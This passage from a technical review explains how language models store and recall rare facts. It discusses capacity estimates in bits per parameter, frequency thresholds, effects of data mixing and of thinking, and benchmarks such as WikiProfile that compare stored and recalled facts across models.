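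Nadkarni and colleagues' method of editing training text between checkpoints could help settle this. They used it to measure effects on accuracy, but researchers could also use it to remove many of the documents that name countries and their capitals, then estimate the linear formula in the models trained on the original and edited text. If the formula worked less well in the second model, even for countries that both models answered correctly, this would be good evidence that frequency affects the form itself.

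The suite from Gottesman and colleagues could make the counts more precise because every entity mention in its training text is labelled. It includes 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters and about 4,000 saved checkpoints. Its main drawback for this purpose is its small corpus. OLMo 1B needed an average of more than 4,000 co-occurrences, and few pairs of names are likely to appear together that often in Wikipedia alone.

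## How much a model can store and which facts are left out

A model's parameters have to hold everything it learns, from spelling and grammar to birthplaces. If the training text contains more than the parameters can hold, the model will lack some of it no matter how long it trains. To find out how much fits, researchers first have to measure the information in facts in bits.

### Counting facts in bits

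A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one university out of 300 equally likely ones takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. The length of the university's name makes almost no difference, because the model can learn the list of names once and reuse it for every person. The table applies this calculation to the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li invented.

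| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Employer's city | fixed by the employer | 0 |

The attributes add up to about 47 bits per person. The pronoun adds one more bit, and the name adds about 12 if the data contains 100,000 names out of 160 million possible ones. All 100,000 people together take about 6 million bits.

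A model can also hold part of a fact. If it has narrowed the 300 universities down to 75 equally likely ones, it has 2 of the 8.2 bits. Those 2 bits lower the loss, but the model will still rarely give the right answer.

### Two bits per parameter

In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), a follow-up to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must be storing. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held across model sizes, depths and widths, and for the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs. After 100 exposures, the GPT-2 models stored only about 1 bit per parameter, and the Llama and Mistral models stored 1.3 times less.

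At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 124 million parameters can store the facts about roughly 4.5 million of these people. In the earlier experiments, a model of this size memorised 100,000 biographies but could not answer questions about them. Those biographies would have filled less than 3% of its capacity, so lack of room doesn't explain the failure.

The facts seem to be packed quite tightly. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, stored nearly as much as ordinary ones. One design that used 8.8% of its parameters per token had a capacity lower by a factor of only 1.3.

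Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that these sources contain 20.5 billion words and guess that those words hold fewer than 14 billion bits, or less than 0.7 bits per word. To store 14 billion bits, the model would need to see every fact about 1,000 times and could not use its parameters for anything else.

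Real training text contains much besides useful facts, and this low-value text does the most harm to facts that are already rare. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on data in which seven eighths of the tokens were low-value text, which they call junk. Models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than models given the same number of exposures without junk. The shortfall was a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text, much as a web address might identify Wikipedia articles, reduced the shortfall at 100 exposures to a factor of 2.

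### Why estimates of capacity differ

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted facts instead of bits. They trained models with 20 million to 500 million parameters on a table of real companies, with details such as founding dates and registration numbers. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts for which a model gives at least 95% of the answers exactly right. For a fixed number of passes through the data (epochs), capacity rose in a straight line with model size. For a fixed size, it levelled off as the number of epochs E grew:

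C = C* − a × e^(−bE)

C* is the most the model can ever hold, and a and b are constants. Capacity was close to this limit after about 1,000 epochs, while models trained for fewer than 35 epochs could hardly memorise facts to the 95% standard. To check the limit, the researchers gave a model 10% more facts than its estimated maximum, and it still failed to memorise them all after 3,000 epochs.

They estimate that memorising the 15 billion statements in Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 epochs, or about 67 parameters per fact. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they trained was thousands of times smaller. The model size needed also depends heavily on what counts as general knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li's 14 billion bits would be less than one bit per Wikidata statement.

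Repeating a fact in another form can use up capacity too. Lu and colleagues trained a model to give a company's registration number from its name and the name from the number, and the two directions took up about as much capacity as unrelated facts. This fits the evidence that models store the two directions separately. When details were related, such as a company's type and the code for that type, learning one did help the model memorise the other.

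Other estimates come from data with no meaning. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues, who trained GPT-style models on random sequences. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) uses random strings of 100 zeros and ones, some of which appear far more often than others.

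| Study | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0 to 2.2 for larger sets |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings, uneven frequencies | about 0.5 to 1 |

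These figures measure different things. In a random sequence, every token is new information that counts towards the total. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and how to connect a fact to a name in any order, which uses parameters without adding to the count of facts. Nguyen and colleagues count a string only once the model predicts 90% of its digits correctly, so partly learned strings contribute nothing, and the rarer strings had few exposures. Lu and colleagues' 95% standard also ignores partial knowledge.

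Basareh and colleagues dispute that capacity grows linearly with model size. They searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise a set of triples perfectly, and found that the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A model 19 numbers wide memorised 49,920 facts. It had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which would mean about 150 bits for each of those parameters.

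But the embedding table has a row for each of the 16,640 entities, which adds about 316,000 parameters. Including these gives 2.2 bits per parameter, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. In another test, the researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used far fewer entities and more relations, which shrank the table. The required width rose from 6 to about 46. The embedding table seems to have stored much of the information. Most language models can't rely on it this way because they have a fixed vocabulary and split rare names into several tokens.

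About 2 bits per parameter is a reasonable estimate of a model's storage capacity for facts that appear very often in its training data, under good training conditions. The estimate is much too high for facts that appear rarely.

### Why rare facts lose out

Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so a fact that comes up often counts for more than one that comes up rarely. Suppose a model can store M bits in total. If fact i accounts for a share fᵢ of the predictions, contains Hᵢ bits and has mᵢ bits stored, then

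average loss = Σ fᵢ × (Hᵢ − mᵢ), with Σ mᵢ ≤ M

Storing one more bit of fact i lowers the average loss by fᵢ. To minimize loss, a model with limited capacity should therefore store facts in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent, until the space runs out.

This example uses ten invented facts of 8 bits each, so each has 256 equally likely answers. Their frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the first accounts for 34% of the predictions and the tenth for 3.4%. The model can store 40 of the 80 bits.

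| What the model stores | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 |
| The five rarest facts | 6.2 |
| Half of every fact | 4.0 |
| The five most frequent facts | 1.8 |

Storing the five most frequent facts is best, although it leaves the model with no information about the other five. Training for longer would not change this. A model with room for 48 bits would also store the sixth fact, which is why larger models know rarer facts. Li uses such a frequency cutoff to estimate the size of closed models from the obscure facts they know.

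Facts also share the model's limited capacity with everything else it learns from the text. A rule of grammar improves predictions in millions of sentences, so storing it reduces overall prediction error far more per bit than storing an obscure person's birthplace.

The argument assumes that training finds the best allocation, but adjusting the parameters gradually may not find it. Nguyen and colleagues provide some support for the argument, since their models memorised strings roughly in order of frequency. Lu and colleagues also found that models favour frequent facts, but that they favour difficult ones too. The argument doesn't predict a preference for difficult facts, because under it the value of a bit depends only on how often it is needed.

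### Sudden changes when facts compete with web text

Facts that are equally frequent in a dataset should all become worth storing at about the same point. Gu, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) by training Pythia models on a mixture of web pages and invented biographies. The mixing ratio r is the share of biographies in the training text.

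A 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing at mixing ratios up to 0.25, and improved steadily only above 0.3. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. The researchers tested no ratios between 0.3 and 0.4, so the change may be less abrupt than it looks. When they held the mixing ratio fixed and increased the model's size, accuracy also stayed near zero at first, then rose quickly to above 60%.

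Longer training barely helped. At a ratio of 0.2, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each biography, three times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li needed to reach 2 bits per parameter. The model also had enough capacity for the biographies. If they contain about as much information as the original ones, they would fill little more than a tenth of it.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who should start with the items worth the most per kilogram. Suppose the first million bits spent on web text lower the loss by 6 units, the second million by 4, the third by 3, the fourth by 2.4 and the fifth by 1.9, while each million bits spent on biographies lowers it by 2. A model with room for 4 million bits then reaches the lowest loss by storing only web text, and one with room for 6 million does so by using the extra 2 million for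 biographies. If a larger share of biographies in the training data raises their value to 3.5 units per million bits, the best allocation for the smaller model switches half of its capacity to them at once.

The proof follows the same reasoning. If the model spends m₁ bits on biographies and m₂ on web text, its loss is

L = r × F₁(m₁) + (1 − r) × F₂(m₂), with m₁ + m₂ = M

F₁ is a straight line because all biographies are equally frequent, so every stored bit adds the same value, p. F₂ flattens out because the most useful patterns in web text are stored first. The best allocation uses all capacity for web text until the next bit there would add less than p. It then stores biographies until all of them are stored, and uses any remaining capacity for web text.

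To find where the switch happens, Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text follows a power law, F₂(m) = C + A × m^(−α). The next bit of web text is then worth (1 − r) × αA × m^(−α−1), while a bit of biography is worth r × p. Setting these equal gives, for small r,

critical r ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

A single fact appears in the whole mixture with frequency r × p, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should also fall as 1 / M^(α+1).

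The researchers tested this with biographies of varying frequency that made up 1% of the training text. They estimated α from the loss on web text and used it to predict an exponent of 1.28. The measured exponent was 1.15, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. In three families of open models, the popularity needed for 60% accuracy on PopQA also fell roughly as a power law as model size increased, although the slope varied between families.

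Testing a data mixture on a small model first may therefore mislead developers, because a knowledge-rich source could be very useful to a large model even if it doesn't help the small one.

### Learning more from fewer facts

The theory also suggests that discarding some of the facts can help a model that is just below the threshold. If the number of biographies is halved but their share of the training text stays the same, each one appears twice as often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies.

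| Biographies kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | near zero |
| 62.5% | near zero |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

The percentages appear to cover the full set, including the people the researchers removed, so the model that saw a quarter of the biographies learned nearly everything in them. On real Wikipedia biographies, keeping half of the people quadrupled the number of facts learned. The researchers also added very short summaries that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. When these summaries roughly tripled how often each fact appeared, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

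These results fit the capacity argument, but discarding biographies also shortens the interval between exposures to the rest. A model that forgets facts between exposures could benefit from the shorter interval alone, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of limited capacity from that of forgetting.

*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when the facts exceed a model's capacity, accuracy falls below what that capacity would allow, and that the shortfall is greater when some facts are much more frequent than others.

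The ten-fact example suggests why. With room for 40 bits, the model could store five complete facts and answer five questions correctly. If all ten facts were equally frequent, storing half of each would give the same average loss. But that would only narrow each answer to 16 candidates, so the model would get fewer than one question in ten right. Training to reduce average loss therefore doesn't favor the more useful solution.

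Uneven frequencies can add to the problem because training weights facts by how often they appear, while a test usually counts them equally. For example, a model might have room for either one 40-bit fact or five 8-bit facts. If the 40-bit fact is slightly more frequent than each of the others, storing it gives a lower loss but only one correct answer instead of five. Rare facts also get fewer exposures, and a model stores less per parameter when it has seen each fact fewer times.

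*The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a simple example of overload. It trained Qwen3-8B on growing numbers of independent invented facts while limiting how many parameters could change. The model rarely made errors when it had few facts to learn. As the number of facts grew, its error rate rose towards that of random guessing, though more slowly when more parameters could change.

Ye and colleagues' remedy uses only the training loss to choose data, limiting the number of facts and making their frequencies more even. According to a summary of *Cram Less to Fit More* for general readers, the method skips facts that take up space but that the model can't learn, and gives more weight to rarer facts that it can. On partly artificial data, the method raised accuracy to the capacity limit.

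The researchers also trained GPT-2 Small, with 110 million parameters, from scratch on a version of Wikipedia with annotated facts. With the selected data, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with the full text, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text. Under ordinary training, then, the larger model memorised only about 1.3 times as many facts as the smaller one, despite having more than ten times as many parameters. Too few exposures to each fact, rather than a lack of capacity, probably limited the larger model.

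### Interference in smaller models

Limited capacity may not be the only reason small models miss rare material. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small model can fail to learn something rare even when its parameters could represent it, because updates from common text keep undoing what it has learned.

This explanation was first worked out for simple networks that learn 32 numerical tasks of varying frequency. Once a network has learned the common tasks well, its errors on them are small, so training on them barely changes its parameters. A wide network reaches this point with capacity left over, and what it learns about a rare task can then accumulate. A narrow network never fully learns the common tasks, so they continue to change its parameters strongly and erase what it learned about the rare task before that task comes up again.

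The researchers then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two new tasks. One was to compare tokens according to an arbitrary order, and the other was a form of addition. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. The models also did worse when 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches than when the same number were spread out, one per batch.

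The researchers measured interference as the similarity between the direction in which the comparison task pushed certain parameters and the direction in which ordinary text pushed them. A similarity of 0 means the two are unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly 0, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text often happened to push along the same line as the task and drowned out its signal.

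This could explain why larger models forget less between exposures, but the experiment tested rules rather than facts. Each example of a rule can help a model with the others, whereas learning one person's birthplace doesn't help it predict another's. Interference could therefore be worse for facts, and repeating the experiment with invented biographies would test this.

Larger models may also learn more from each exposure. Nguyen and colleagues found that their larger models memorised random strings after fewer presentations, and that models memorised faster as training went on. When the researchers replaced all the strings, the models forgot the old set but learned the new set faster than they had learned the first. The largest one-layer model memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. Chang and colleagues saw no such speed-up between OLMo's checkpoints, perhaps because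 most of it had happened before the first checkpoint.

### Facts seen only once

In 2024, Kalai and Vempala argued that the share of facts seen exactly once sets an approximate lower limit on how often a calibrated model makes errors. They used the Good–Turing estimate, by which if 20% of the facts in a sample occur only once, the chance that the next fact will be new is also about 20%. A model is calibrated in their sense if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. It must therefore state something new about 20% of the time, and if it can't tell true facts from plausible false ones, most of these statements will be wrong. They assumed that the training examples are a random sample, that the facts follow no pattern from which the model could infer them, and that false alternatives greatly outnumber true ones. The argument applies to a model that always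 states a fact. A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but its output then no longer matches the training text.

Abstaining does not remove the limits set by storage, though. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, consider a model that has seen every true fact and must decide which claims to accept. If it retains R bits per fact and accepts a share a of the true claims, then the share of false claims it accepts is at least

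2^(−(R + h(a)) / a), where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

With 2 bits per fact, a model that accepts every true claim must also accept at least 25% of the false ones. This matches the earlier example, in which 2 bits narrowed 300 universities to 75. If the model accepts only half of the true claims, the minimum falls to 1.6%. The model can therefore accept fewer false claims, but only by rejecting many facts that it saw in training.

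The formula applies when true claims are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones and follow no pattern. Real facts often follow patterns, and a model that learns them can judge whether some claims it has never seen are true. Xu and colleagues show that learning these patterns also takes up part of the model's limited capacity to store information, which leaves less for facts that no pattern can predict.

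## Rare facts in the largest current models

The largest models have room for far more facts than the models in most of the experiments so far, but they still make mistakes about obscure subjects. A model that gets a rare fact wrong may never have stored it, or may have stored it but be unable to produce it when asked. Calderon and colleagues call these two cases empty shelves and lost keys. They built a test, WikiProfile, designed to tell the two apart in models whose parameters and training data are secret.

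### Ten questions about each fact

The facts in WikiProfile come from the opening sections of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for names, dates and other entities that were hard to guess but the only correct way to continue the preceding text. It then wrote questions about them and used Google Search to check that each question had only one answer. The researchers dropped every fact that had a question fail this check, which left 2,150 facts.

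One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. The ten questions about it fall into three groups:

- Two questions test storage by giving the model the article up to the point where Paterson's name appears.
- Four closed-book questions test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band. In each pair, one question keeps close to the article's wording and the other uses everyday language.
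- The last four are multiple-choice versions of the closed-book questions.

A fact counts as stored if the model passes either storage question, and as known if it passes all four closed-book questions. "Known" is therefore a strict version of "extractable". The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking and collected more than four million answers. They sorted the facts into five profiles, shown here as percentages for four of the models.

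| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Stored, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Stored, not known | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not stored, known only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither stored nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 stored 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, despite having stored them. With thinking, these rates fell to 11% and 12%.

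Recall improved steadily with size in the four Gemma 3 models, which knew 6%, 24%, 37% and 47% of their stored facts without thinking, from smallest to largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude from these models that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall better. The share of facts in the "stored, not known" profile did rise, from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. But that share can rise even when recall improves, because a model that stores more facts has more it can fail to recall.

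The strict standard also makes the recall problem look larger. By that standard, GPT-5 knew about 65% of its stored facts without thinking, but it passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9% of them. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40–50% of the facts they did not know. A "lost key" is therefore often a fact that the model can supply when asked in the original direction.

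### Popular and rare facts

Calderon and colleagues studied rarity by comparing facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Measure | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts known without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts known with or without thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

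The model therefore knew about 60 of every 100 rare facts directly, had stored another 35 but did not know them without thinking, and had not stored the other five or six. Popularity affected recall more than storage in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models.

This is good evidence that failures of recall cause most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on these rare facts, but weaker evidence that rarity no longer affects storage. The storage test was so easy for this model that its score on popular facts could be only slightly higher than its score on rare ones. The model still failed to store rare facts 11 times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), but it failed to recall stored rare facts only 2.4 times as often as stored popular ones. The gap in storage could be much wider on a harder set of facts.

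The recall gap resembles the main result of the biography experiments, in which models memorised uniform text but could not answer questions about it. The rest of the web probably words the facts on obscure pages in few other ways, so the gap may come from too little variety as well as too few exposures. Page views can't separate these two causes. The researchers expect a more direct measure of frequency to show a stronger effect.

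### Recognising an answer in reverse

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. However, a model that stores only the forward direction could also choose the right option. If the question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed and the options include Love and Money, the model can use what it has stored about that band's members. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that models store the two directions separately.

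Thinking may work similarly, since a model can generate candidate bands and then check each one. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when the question takes only one step, such as naming a bassist. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but did not know without thinking, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that they had not stored. Some of this recovery may be due to chance, because a fact counts as known if the model passes either with or without thinking, and a second attempt can turn a near miss into a pass.

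Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to think, thinking increased the share of questions that the models answered correctly almost every time. More varied answers alone would not explain this increase, because variety would only make a correct answer turn up occasionally. When only instructed to reason step by step, the Gemma models, which had no such training, gave at least one correct answer to more questions but were consistently correct on fewer.

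Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism in three models that can answer with thinking on or off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a difficult set of short factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. They generated 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

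pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 3% and pass@10 is 27%.

Thinking raised pass@k in every model on both sets, often most clearly at high k, so it helped models produce correct answers that they almost never gave without it. It helped no more with questions labelled as complex than with simple ones, so breaking questions into steps is unlikely to be the main reason it helps.

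Some of the benefit of reasoning came from producing more tokens before the answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The model's own reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9%, so the meaningless text produced most of the gain. A single copy of the phrase helped less, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for further computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance declined when the repeated text exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

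The content of the reasoning also mattered, particularly for the chance that at least one of many attempts would be correct. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from reasoning like this, removed any that revealed the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. The model did clearly better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. The researchers call this effect factual priming.

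Priming can also mislead a model, because the model may invent the related facts. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably cause more errors in both reasoning and answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared reasoning with and without errors for the same question. They plotted one success rate against the other and found a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Random error in the rates would also lower the slope, so the result is only weak evidence that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

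Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. They conclude that, by default, the models do not reason in the way that best helps recall, so results from default reasoning may understate what the models have stored.

### What the storage test leaves open

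The finding that models store 95–98% of the facts depends on how Calderon and colleagues test storage. The text before the missing entity has a median length of 100 words and must allow only one correct answer, so a model that never learned the fact might still work it out from the passage. They tried to exclude guessable answers and turned thinking off, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model passed the test for only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the passages don't make the answer obvious. But larger models are better at inference and may work out answers from clues that a small model can't use.

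Similar passages about events after a model's training ended would be a good control. The model can't have stored those facts, so its score would show how often the context alone is enough to answer correctly.

The passages may also prime recall, as the related facts did in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. The storage result would still hold, because a related fact can only help a model recall something it has already stored. But "stored" would then include facts that the model can produce only with about a paragraph of help.

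A larger limitation is the choice of facts. The researchers selected facts that models were likely to have stored, so that they could study small models too. Even the rarest come from the opening of a Wikipedia article, and other websites often copy Wikipedia. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash met the four-question standard for 45% of the WikiProfile facts but answered only 20.6% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, even though each fact there needed just one correct answer. We therefore can't use the WikiProfile figures to estimate what share of rare facts in general the largest models have stored.

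### Why rewording the question made no difference

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing formal and everyday wordings, covering every model with and without thinking. They found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. In the biography experiments, by contrast, variety of wording and order determined whether a model could answer at all.

Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of the training text and asked each question in only one way, whereas WikiProfile varies the wording of the question and leaves the training text unchanged. A large model has also been trained on an enormous number of questions in many styles, and on varied text about other people and places from which it can learn to attach facts to names. It should therefore have little trouble recognising that two questions mean the same thing.

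The comparison also uses overall success rates, which would be equal if everyday wording made 50 facts easier and another 50 harder. Nishida and colleagues found many such changes in both directions when they replaced an entity's name with an alternative one, but WikiProfile's rewordings usually keep the names.

The gap between the storage questions and the closed-book questions may still reflect the effect from the biography experiments. The storage questions include the text that normally surrounds a fact, while the closed-book questions remove nearly all of it. Large models seem to handle new phrasing but still depend on familiar context for some facts.

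### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes test much rarer facts. Of the 1,400 questions, 557 concern Wikidata entities such as bridges, museums and towns, and 345 concern computer scientists, some with very few citations. For each scientist, a model must name their research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. GPT-5 generated another 401 questions, mostly easy ones, and most of the rest were added by hand. Li dropped 89 flawed questions, most of them ambiguous, and tested 201 models on the others.

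Because accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size in open models, Li can reverse the calculation for closed ones:

N = 10^((A − β) / α)

N is the estimated number of parameters in billions, A is the accuracy as a fraction, β is the line's intercept and α is its slope (0.159). Each additional 10 percentage points of accuracy therefore multiplies the estimated size by 4.3.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
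|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

Li held out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The largest closed models are harder to estimate because very few open models have a trillion parameters or more. An independent check, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found problems in an earlier version of the method, and Li then changed it considerably by revising the scoring and removing ambiguous questions. One reader of that check pointed out that developers may see little value in training on extremely obscure facts,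 in which case the method would underestimate the size of newer models.

Storage still limits models in Li's results but hardly does in those from WikiProfile, because the two studies mostly concern different facts. GPT-5 stored 95% of the Wikipedia facts but answered only 43.9% of the questions in Li's second-hardest tier. In the hardest tier, the best models scored between about 22% and 28%, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

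The two studies disagree about what a wrong answer means. Li treats accuracy as a measure of how much a model has stored, but each question has one wording and no supporting context, so a stored fact that the model can't recall counts as missing. This doesn't necessarily make the size estimates wrong, because the open models used to fit the line have recall failures too. But the method will overestimate the size of closed models if they are better at recall than open models of the same size.

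The effect of thinking on accuracy suggests where storage becomes the main problem. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking raised Li's accuracy measure by an average of 2.3 points. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared in the hardest tier. This would make sense if models have stored many of the moderately obscure facts but few of the hardest ones, though thinking might also fail to reach some very weakly stored facts. Giving models the source text for Li's hardest questions, as in WikiProfile, would help separate these explanations.

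Li's data also shows why an entity's popularity is a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about it. For entities with articles in no more than five language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 30% of questions about names and 26% about years. For entities with articles in at least 16 editions, the figures were 73% and 47%. Text about a famous bridge nearly always gives its name but seldom the year it opened. The widening gap fits the idea that models need exposure to each particular fact, though years may also be harder to learn or guess.

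### Wrong answers and refusals

Models that know similar numbers of facts can respond very differently to questions they can't answer. For the three hardest tiers, Li took the questions each model did not get right and measured how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

| Model | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
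| Smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| Claude models, average | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | 3–4% |

GPT-4.1 almost never admitted that it didn't know, while the small GPT-5 models nearly always did.

Refusals also make it harder to tell how much a model has stored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Sonnet 4 may have stored just as many facts but need higher confidence to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 also refuses often, which probably explains its surprisingly low size estimate. WikiProfile leaves refusals out of its question grades, so it partly avoids this problem.

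### How the 2022 extrapolation has fared

Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022, by extrapolating a straight-line trend, that a model would need at least a quadrillion parameters to match people on rare facts. Results from current models suggest that this kind of extrapolation is unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 60% of the least popular WikiProfile facts without thinking, and about 79% when facts it recalled only with thinking are included. Its size is not public, and these facts may be more common than the ones in the 2022 study, so this result isn't a direct test of the estimate.

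Extrapolating a straight line from the open models' scores on Li's second-hardest tier of questions gives an absurd estimate of GPT-5.5's size. Among open models, accuracy in this tier rose by only 7.7 points for each tenfold increase in size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5% without thinking, while GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. Extending the line from DeepSeek's score would give GPT-5.5 about 6 quintillion parameters, or some 6 million terabytes at one byte per parameter. Part of the gap in scores comes from how Li chose the questions. This tier contains questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and Kimi K2.5, an open model, did not, which tends to lower open models' scores. Even so, the estimate is consistent with accuracy on obscure facts following an S-curve.

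The 2022 line is also based on fixed training data. Kandpal and colleagues searched five collections totalling 2.1 terabytes, or roughly half a trillion tokens. The Arabic-centred models in *Jais 3* (2026) build on an open family in which most models were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens, although about 10 trillion tokens of the training mixture were synthetic. A fact with 50 relevant documents in 2022 could have many more in a corpus of that size. If the BLOOM trend still applied, ten times as many relevant documents would raise accuracy by about ten points without a larger model.

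The line also did not account for thinking. With thinking on, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score in Li's second-hardest tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. This gain was unusually large, but it shows that accuracy on rare facts can improve greatly without more parameters.

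## Ways to make rare facts reliable

Thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Other remedies supply the missing fact in the prompt, rewrite the text that states it, or store it in dedicated parameters. Their results also give some evidence about why models fail on rare facts.

### Supplying the text with the question

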